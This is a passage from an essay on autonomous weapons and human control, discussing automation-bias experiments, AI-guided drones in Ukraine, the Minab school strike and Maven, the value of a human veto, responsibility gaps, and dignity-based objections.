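Researchers call the Patriot crews' mistake automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good automated advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) tested for both in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

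Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But switching was not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. The advice was also wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about who defers to AI than about who is wrong to do so.

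Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the first study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but the description had little effect on the civilians.

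This result gives some reason to hope that training can make people better supervisors. But the cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools had become much more familiar, and none of them was under fire. It is also unclear which part of their education helped, if any did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people undervalue good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading. Together, the cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The reported total is 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

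Tests in other fields also suggest that bad advice harms performance more than good advice improves it. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI help made people either slightly better or much worse at their tasks, and experts often struggled to notice the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

Small attack drones often lose their radio link in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or a hill in the way. Ukrainian companies have responded with software that keeps the drone on course after the operator has marked a target. Drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for those without it, according to a 2025 think-tank report by Kateryna Bondar, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025). At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew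 would need nearly seven manually steered drones for each hit, but only one or two with autonomous navigation.

Other figures support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that a module called TFL-1, which steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, hit the target in all of its first ten test launches. A module with a 75 per cent hit rate would still hit ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports a success rate above 80 per cent for the longer-range Hornet drone, citing a Russian Telegram channel.

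Some soldiers were less impressed. One told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting systems his unit had tested were "raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly against moving vehicles. In the same article, the industry figure Vitaliy Goncharuk said that Russia had done far better by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. This suggests that much of the benefit of self-guidance comes from letting a drone continue its attack after losing its radio link, and that a human pilot with a reliable link may do as well or better.

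All these figures measure whether a drone hit its target, not whether the target was lawful. *Ukranian Drones* describes a soldier who chose a building and then switched a drone to AI control. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building, where piloted drones had missed. That doesn't establish whether soldiers were inside or whether the strike harmed them. Better guidance would also make attacks on civilians deadlier. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a *Washington Post* report that Russian drones were indiscriminately targeting civilians in Kherson.

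Software is worse at choosing targets than at following them. Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times show that Maven, the American military's main targeting software, correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven correctly identified fewer than 30 per cent. A Ukrainian developer told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. The Pentagon figures were published in 2024, so newer versions of Maven may do better.

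Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that such systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. That may be changing. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes relied on AI for both guidance and targeting. Martyshchenko, writing for Radio Svoboda, quoted a speaker who was pleased that the AI can mark a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see. An operator in that position can't verify the target by looking at it. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

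### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, though the head of its Central Command testified that the explosion "correlated" with an American attack.

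This was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because a Tomahawk steers itself to a place that people have chosen. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir's Maven system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposed ways to strike. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven doesn't select targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

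The main accounts agree that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They disagree about why nobody noticed the mistake:

- **Human error.** The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from old information. Public sources showed a school, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare old and new images had little reason for doubt. A *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to an intelligence error. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that the site was a school.
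- **Too much reliance on AI.** Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that this contributed, along with old imagery and staffing cuts. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) adds ignored warnings to the list.
- **Speed.** Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but turned it into strikes faster and left fewer chances to verify it.
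- **The Pentagon's own practices.** Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, places Minab alongside American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). This could be true even if the military relied on the software too much, because a program can work as designed and still pass on a false record that people trust more than they should.

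The argument about speed is plausible but harder to prove. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One person reviewing 1,000 targets without a break in that time would have 86 seconds for each. The military obviously used more than one person, but it has not said how many, or how long anyone spent on Minab. By late November the military had still not released its findings, so we can't tell from the public evidence how much each cause contributed.

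The school strike shows why human approval was not enough. Whoever approved it had the authority to stop it, but apparently relied on the same false record as everyone else. Another approval based on that record would not have helped, but a recent photograph might have saved the school. Central Command has since made dozens of changes to Maven so that it flags inconsistencies and helps analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven still can't correct the underlying databases. In this case, software that checked the information people supplied might have been a better safeguard than another person reviewing the software's output.

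### When a person's veto helps

When a person and a program disagree about whether something is a military target, letting the person decide makes attacks more accurate only if the person is right more than half the time. Suppose that half of all objects are targets, that the person judges 84 per cent of objects correctly, like the Pentagon's analysts, and that the person and the program make their mistakes independently.

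| Software's accuracy | Chance that the person is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 78% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 95% | 22% |
| 99% | 5% |

A person who overrules software that is 95 per cent accurate is usually wrong. But killing civilians is worse than missing a tank. If a wrongful attack counts as ten times as bad as a missed target, holding fire is better whenever the chance that the object is civilian exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. A person who is right in only 22 per cent of disagreements should therefore still be able to stop an attack. If the software is 99 per cent accurate, the veto does more harm than good even with this weighting.

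When the software advises holding fire and the person wants to attack, however, the same weighting requires the person to be at least 91 per cent likely to be right, and no row meets that threshold. So the case for letting people cancel attacks is much stronger than the case for letting them start attacks against a machine's advice. A rule that only requires "human control" doesn't distinguish between the two.

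The assumption that people and software make mistakes independently is the most likely to fail. At Minab, both relied on the same false record. Habit may also lead people to stop checking. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation therapy machine that halted so often with meaningless errors that its operators restarted it dozens of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, they pressed the same key and gave patients repeated overdoses.

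Human involvement therefore helps when the person has information that the machine lacks, enough time to use it, and the power to stop the attack. It makes no difference when the person sees only what the machine reports, or approves out of habit. It does harm when stress or overconfidence leads the person to overrule a machine that is right, as on the Vincennes. The students in Tel Aviv made a milder version of the same mistake, and would have done better by copying their classification system. The delay a person adds can also do harm, for example when a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

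### If the machine were reliable enough

If a weapon identified targets, weighed civilian harm and cancelled attacks more reliably than any available person, anyone who valued human control only for its outcomes would have no reason to keep a person in the loop, and might have a reason to remove one. Arkin would accept this conclusion. Policy on cars has already moved this way, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumes that they need a human driver (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

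One reply is that nobody could show that a weapon had met this standard. Car makers can test their vehicles over millions of miles in ordinary traffic, but an enemy deliberately changes the conditions, and armies often never learn whom they hit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certification before purchase, to establish where a system can be trusted and when it is most likely to fail. Certification would help with recognising tanks but much less with judging proportionality, because a test needs correct answers to compare with, and experienced commanders disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. A test could measure how often a machine agrees with a panel of commanders, but the panel might be wrong.

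This reply is strong for now, but it could weaken as the technology and testing improve. It is also weaker where the task is narrow. For example, few people would insist that a human approve each shot at an incoming missile over open sea.

Even a very reliable weapon would be reliable only under certain conditions, and someone would have to identify those conditions and keep the weapon within them, as the handlers did when they kept their anti-tank weapon away from farmland. Reliability therefore weakens the case for contemporaneous control much more than the case for prior control.

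Making each attack more reliable can also increase total harm if it makes attacks cheaper and faster. An army that halves its rate of wrongful strikes but carries out three times as many strikes overall will carry out 50 per cent more wrongful ones. People who slow a campaign down may therefore prevent harm even if they never correct a target. However, this argument supports limiting the pace of attacks, which an army could do without having a person approve each strike.

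The last reply is to accept the inference but deny that only outcomes matter. The ICRC argues that the intent of the person who activates a weapon must be closely connected to the consequences of the particular attack, and that it is not enough for people to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than any soldier and still not meet this condition, and someone would have to answer for the mistakes it did make.

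## Who is responsible when an independent weapon kills wrongly?

A court can try a soldier who murders prisoners, but if an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, it is less clear whom a court should try or whom the victims' families should blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that a wrongful harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps.

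Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft identifies them correctly. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want revenge for other robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

### Sparrow's argument

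The first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. Sparrow thinks that fighting without meeting this condition shows contempt for the people killed. Their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why, and rules such as the ban on attacking civilians have to bind someone. He accepts that war includes some accidents for which no one is responsible, so a weapon fails his condition only if its nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

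He then considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers are at fault if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

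Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target, and is responsible if they do. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's order influences but doesn't determine what it does. Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for those choices.

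The third candidate is the machine. In Sparrow's view, responsible agents must be capable of deserving punishment, and punishment must make them suffer in a way other people can take seriously. An army could dock a robot's wages or give it electric shocks, but a grieving family would hardly feel that anyone had been punished. If a robot could suffer in the required way, it would be a moral person. Its destruction would then matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to war to spare soldiers.

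Since none of the three candidates can justly be held responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. An army could still punish the commander to avoid an injustice to the dead, but that would be unjust to the commander. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions and so aren't fully under their officers' control, but who don't understand enough to bear full responsibility.

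### How much independence the argument needs

Sparrow has in mind machines that act on reasons of their own. These reasons come from internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, which the machine revises as it learns. He says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. So the missile that searches a small area for one model of tank is ethically like artillery, and the Ukrainian drones that find targets with recognition software probably are too. If their software mistakes a tractor for a tank, the mistake is a classification error and involves no decision about whether to spare the driver. A weapon run by an AI agent that made and revised its own plans would be closer to the machines Sparrow has in mind.

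Even for such a weapon, it is hard to say what choosing a target involves beyond unpredictability. Sparrow insists that it involves something more, but admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target must remain "somewhat mysterious". If it involves nothing more, the artillery comparison holds and the commander is responsible.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had made a less demanding argument in 2004, one that doesn't require machines with values. In a passage quoted in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019), he claims that with machines that learn, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. This argument could apply to a present-day weapon whose recognition software has an undiscovered flaw.

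Sparrow also thinks that anti-personnel mines fail his condition, because no one takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. Since a mine makes no choices, his condition can fail without any machine taking over the decision, because people leave open who will die.

### What independence could remove

"Responsible" has several meanings, and a weapon's independence affects them differently. People are causally responsible for a death if their actions helped bring it about, and legally responsible if a court could convict them or order them to pay. Himmelreich distinguishes two aspects of moral responsibility, accountability and answerability. Blame and resentment are appropriate towards people who are accountable, while people who are answerable must explain their reasons, and perhaps apologise, even if they did nothing wrong. Responsibility can also mean a duty to repair the harm, for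 example by compensating the victims.

| Kind of responsibility | Could the weapon's independence remove it? |
|---|---|
| Causal | No. Whoever launched the weapon still helped cause the death. |
| Blame | Sometimes, if no one could have foreseen or prevented the death. A reckless launch remains blameworthy. |
| Duty to answer | Not while a person chose to launch the weapon. |
| Criminal liability | Often, because most war crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. |
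| Duty to repair | No. A state can compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. |

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to a much older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, matter to responsibility. People who think that being responsible simply means being a fair target of resentment will find a gap wherever no one behaved badly, while those who also count answering for harm and repairing it will find fewer gaps.

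Criminal liability is the most vulnerable of the five. The law has tools for cases in which one person causes harm through another, as IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out in discussing work by the legal scholar Neha Jain. Not all of these tools fit machines. Command responsibility, for instance, makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented or punished, and a machine can't commit a crime or be punished. Still, the legal scholar Marta Bo disputes that targeting mistakes will always leave gaps in accountability (*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, 2025).

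### The commander who takes a risk

Himmelreich replies that commanders control more than Sparrow's argument allows. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that meets two conditions. The outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave the order, and it would not occur if the commander didn't give it.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander doesn't control whether it bombs one particular truck, because in a similar situation it might have bombed a different truck or none. But the commander does control whether people in the region risk being bombed by it. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control for the commander to be responsible for taking the risk.

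Himmelreich supports this with the example of a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies but is obviously responsible. But the killer has evil intentions, which most commanders don't, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team may deserve no blame, but must still explain why the risk was worth taking.

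Wood (2024) similarly concludes that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows.

The main objection to Himmelreich's account is that being responsible for a risk differs from being responsible for a death. If two commanders launch identical weapons on equally good evidence, and only one weapon kills a family, both took the same risk. On his account they seem equally responsible, and neither is responsible for the deaths as such. The family's relatives may reasonably find this unsatisfying. But the same problem arises for two artillery officers who fire identical barrages, so it doesn't count specifically against autonomous weapons.

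Commanders' ignorance of the risk is a bigger problem for this reply. Himmelreich thinks commanders can foresee mistakes because everyone knows that no weapon is perfect, and armies will test their weapons before using them. But a commander who knows only that mistakes happen doesn't know how large a risk they are taking, as they would if they knew that the weapon misidentifies one vehicle in a hundred. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk a commander took.

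The number of launches also affects who should answer for wrongful killings. Suppose each launch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlawfully killing civilians, independently of the others. A commander who launches 20 weapons has about a 2 per cent chance of causing at least one such attack. Officials who approve 5,000 launches have a chance of over 99 per cent, and should expect about five such attacks. Unlike the commander, they couldn't truthfully say that an unlawful attack was unlikely.

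### The machine as earlier human decisions

Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea of a weapon making genuine decisions without being responsible for them is incoherent. If the weapon is a real agent, it can be responsible and has moral claims of its own. If it isn't, then people made its apparent decisions earlier and built them into it, and those people are responsible for them.

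Sparrow's child soldiers are a good counterexample to the first half of this argument. Children make decisions, and most people think they are only partly responsible for them, which doesn't seem incoherent. The second half is more convincing for existing weapons, whose software does what people trained it to do. But it doesn't establish that anyone is to blame. Hundreds of people may have collected images, trained the software and approved it without any of them making the decision that led to a particular death.

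Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that even a weapon that learns remains bound by its programming, so people are responsible for everything it does. He assesses each person's responsibility by their duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and their causal role. Programmers who worked diligently still have a little responsibility. Commanders and policymakers have the most, because they decide whether to use the weapon and for what. Bellaby adds that responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided up, so blaming a minister doesn't reduce a general's blame.

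Bellaby concludes that it would be unfair to make commanders and politicians accept punishment for a weapon's decisions that they could neither control nor reasonably predict. He treats this as a reason not to build such weapons. It is a good reason if the harm was unpredictable, but a weaker one if they only lacked control. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill can still be responsible for the harm it does, because they knew when they pushed it that they would not be able to control it.

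### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) explains and criticises a different solution, proposed by Taddeo and Blanchard. They agree that it would be unfair to impose responsibility on people for what no one could predict, so they propose that designers, developers and users accept it voluntarily before the weapon is used. In this "moral gambit", they would know that the weapon may do something unforeseen and agree to be morally responsible if it does. To make the gambit fair, military institutions would have to give them enough information to understand the weapon, weigh risks against benefits, audit its use and provide redress for mistakes.

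Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so it wouldn't justify lethal ones, which cause the most concern. It also isn't clear that agreeing to take the blame makes someone blameworthy. A person who volunteers to go to prison for a stranger's crime doesn't become guilty of it. But people can take on duties in advance, including duties to explain what happened and put it right.

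Chomanski doubts that armies would honour the arrangement. He cites an American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first described the strike as necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then called it a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violations of law, two senior commanders recommended that no one be punished, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, according to which American military justice relied largely on soldiers' own reports and let commanders decide whether cases went to trial.

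People carried out the Kabul strike, so a weapon's independence can't explain why no one faced punishment. In practice, many responsibility gaps may come from institutions' reluctance to blame their own members. Making weapons less independent would not narrow those gaps.

If armies did enforce responsibility strictly, Chomanski warns, officers might refuse to use a weapon even when it would save lives. He compares them to drug regulators. In the early 1980s, a team at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but refused to sign because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since armies may tolerate more risk than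 drug regulators do.

Devitt's 2023 chapter *Meaningful Human Command* suggests how commanders could accept responsibility in advance. Before using a weapon, they would work through its behaviour in simulations, slowed down for systems that act too fast for people to follow and sped up for those that spend weeks at sea. They would then record what they had authorised in an "advance control directive". After an incident, investigators could examine the directive to see whether a commander had taken a reasonable risk, though Devitt accepts that it may not fully explain behaviour that no one anticipated.

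### Groups and states

It may be a mistake to look for one responsible person. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes a political and collective form of responsibility for the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems responsible for it. The state chose to buy the weapon, wrote the rules for its use and sent it to war. It can also apologise, pay compensation and withdraw the weapon, which a junior officer cannot do.

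Collective responsibility works well for answering for a wrongful killing and repairing the harm, but less well for assigning blame. The Nuremberg tribunal held that people, rather than abstract entities, commit crimes against international law, and that the law can be enforced only by punishing those people. A state can't go to prison, and the compensation it pays comes from taxpayers who may have opposed the war. If only the state is responsible, an official who ignored warnings about the weapon has little to fear. Collective responsibility therefore works better alongside individual responsibility than in place of it.

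### The person nearest the weapon

Besides the risk of a responsibility gap, there is a risk that blame falls on someone who had little power over what happened. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other signals into moving icons, each labelled friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the labels. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong.

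Such operators are convenient to blame because their approval is on record and their superiors can say that a human being was in charge. But their approval may have made almost no difference to the result, as Douer and Meyer's measure can show. Bellaby considers the soldier who presses the launch button causally insignificant, and holds the people who decided to use the weapon responsible. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack could therefore appear to close the responsibility gap by providing a scapegoat.

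### Experiments on dividing the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people shift responsibility toward a human who works with AI. It reports four studies with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake when processing loans. The first member was always human, the second was either a person or an AI system, and nothing in the story indicated which member was at fault. Participants rated responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member. In some versions, participants imagined being that person.

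| Study | Participants | Whose team, and what it did | Partner was AI | Partner was human | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Own team, discriminated against applicants | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 in total | Others' team, falsified clients' finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | | Others' team, misnumbered files | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Own team, lent more than clients could repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
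| 4 | 601 in total | Others' team, discriminated against applicants | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | | Own team, discriminated against applicants | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In every comparison, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI system, even when they were judging themselves. In the last three studies, they still assigned the AI system about 35 to 45 per cent of the responsibility.

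Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy: people see the AI as working within limits that others set, so the human seems to be the one who could have acted differently. In the second study, participants also rated the autonomy of both team members, and the human's rating was about 18 points higher when the partner was an AI system. In a statistical analysis, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility shifted, or about 44 per cent. Participants' views of how much of a mind the partner had did not explain the shift.

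The evidence about autonomy is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. The researchers also didn't vary how autonomous the AI was, though they suggest testing whether the effect reverses when an AI has broad authority. If their explanation is right, people should shift blame back toward the machine when they think it is more independent, and an army could reduce the blame on its officers just by describing a weapon as highly autonomous.

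None of the studies involved weapons, and the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and analysis plans. The slider also let participants blame only two parties, which left out the bank that introduced the system and the company that built it. For a weapon, these would be the state and the manufacturer.

The experiments measure only whom people blame. If people readily blame the human partner, a responsibility gap may seldom appear in public opinion or in an internal inquiry, but that doesn't make the blame fair. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that the effect could lead to scapegoating.

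### Control, less independence or clear duties

Sparrow's argument supports only a high limit on independence, because it applies to weapons that form and revise their own aims. Missiles and drones that search for a type of target fall well below that limit. Matthias's argument supports a lower limit, which applies to weapons whose mistakes no one can estimate. An army could respect that limit by giving the weapon less to do. It could also test the weapon more thoroughly, stop the software from learning after the tests, or use it only in places like those where it was tested. These other measures would leave the weapon just as independent during an attack, but its commander would know the risk.

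A person is answerable for a wrongful killing only if they chose to launch the weapon, knew roughly how often and in what circumstances it goes wrong, and were free to refuse. These are all forms of control before the attack, and responsibility doesn't require control during it. Having a hurried operator approve each attack may only add someone to blame.

Assigning duties before a weapon is used is necessary but not sufficient. An officer who has to sign for a weapon without knowing its error rate, or without being able to refuse, is being set up to take the blame unfairly. Duties should match what each person or body can control. Engineers can answer for the error rates they report, commanders for where and when they use the weapon, senior officials for how many launches they approve, and the state for compensation.

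Even if everyone took reasonable care, an autonomous weapon would sometimes kill someone such as a farmer, and no one would be to blame. Artillery causes such deaths too. If being killed by an autonomous weapon wrongs the farmer in a way that being killed by a stray shell does not, a responsibility gap cannot be the reason.

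## Is it a wrong in itself to be killed without a human decision?

Suppose an autonomous weapon never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, and its commander has agreed to answer for whatever it does. It finds a sentry at the edge of an enemy camp and kills him. A human sniper could lawfully have done the same. It is not obvious that the sentry has any complaint about the machine that he wouldn't have had about the sniper.

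Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a practical reason to look for a wrong that doesn't depend on how well the weapons perform. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that an objection based only on accuracy lapses once the weapons are accurate enough. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge in 2018, observed that objections independent of the technology were gaining prominence.

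Many people feel that being killed without a human decision is a wrong in itself. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, because harmless things can disgust people and serious wrongs can leave them unmoved. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. The main attempts to explain this appeal to the victim's dignity, the respect that enemies owe each other, and the reasons for which people kill.

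### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro has called for a ban as a matter of preserving "human morality, dignity, justice, and law", in words quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018). Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, gave the argument a fuller form. It has roughly three premises:

- Everyone has a dignity that entitles them to treatment as a separate and irreplaceable individual, even when there is good reason to kill them.
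- Killing someone is compatible with that dignity only if somebody has thought about the particular case and concluded that force is really necessary.
- Machines cannot do this, because they don't understand what a life is worth.

A killing that a machine decides on is therefore arbitrary, even if the target is lawful. Heyns (2017) wrote that drone pilots are physically absent when they fire, but that with autonomous weapons people are also "psychologically" absent, since nobody takes the decision on the spot. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that the weapon turns a human being into something "statistically determined, processed, and rendered actionable".

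On Heyns's version, the wrong is the lack of human control, and specifically that no human has made a judgement about the person being killed. The weapon's independence matters only because it prevents that judgement. An operator who approves a strike after glancing at a symbol on a screen hasn't thought about the case either, so a strike with a person in the loop can wrong its victim in the same way.

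In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) suggests that a sophisticated weapon might have preserving life as its highest goal and risk its own destruction to avoid shooting. It would then take more account of human life than an exhausted soldier does. If Heyns would still object, Haiden argues, the objection must be that the machine isn't conscious. Without experiences, it can't feel the weight of what it does or appreciate that its target has his own point of view.

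Haiden then asks why this should wrong the person who dies, and finds the usual answers weak. One is that nobody can plead with a machine. Haiden replies that a machine could stop shooting when people throw down their weapons, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to soldiers who torture prisoners. (The machine could respond only to appeals that its designers foresaw.) Another is that killing by pressing a button will lead people to see their enemies as vermin. Haiden considers this speculative, and suggests that governments could guard against it by counting the deaths and making commanders justify them. A third is that the weapon's users lose the chance to act morally, but they still decide whether to launch it.

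Dignity also means different things in different cultures, and its meaning has changed over time, as Haiden notes, citing the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey. Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) examines the criticisms and treats dignity as one objection among several, which critics would be unwise to rely on alone.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court appealed to dignity when it ruled that the armed forces could not shoot down an airliner that terrorists had seized, even to save people on the ground. The violation would have been a human decision, however carefully made. The passengers were innocent, unlike soldiers in combat, but the ruling suggests that a considered human judgement isn't enough to make a killing compatible with dignity.

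### Respect for an enemy

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) looks for an objection that does not depend on the responsibility gap described in Sparrow's earlier paper. Sparrow accepts that in limited settings, such as attacks on tanks or warships in a defined area, robots may distinguish targets more reliably than people.

Sparrow's argument starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 account of the moral limits on war. Nagel held that whatever people intentionally do to another person, they must do to him as a person, showing "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Killing can meet this condition. A soldier who asks whether the figure ahead is a civilian accepts that that person may have a right not to be attacked, and so acknowledges his humanity. Sparrow adds that when a robot picks the target, no one relates to the person killed in this way, because in some fundamental sense no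 one decides whether he should live.

This version locates the wrong in the weapon's independence, because the weapon's choice comes between the people who sent it and the people it kills. Sparrow concedes that the argument in this form, its strongest, depends on seeing the robot as the killer. Until machines are real moral agents, it makes at least as much sense to see the robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill someone not yet identified. The relation is then between the officer and the victim, as it is when an officer launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away without knowing who is there. If Lundgren and Wood are right that only science-fiction machines would count as agents, the strong form applies to no existing weapon. Sparrow points out that the more advocates praise a weapon's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to call it a mere tool. However,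 their praise is poor evidence that the weapon is an agent.

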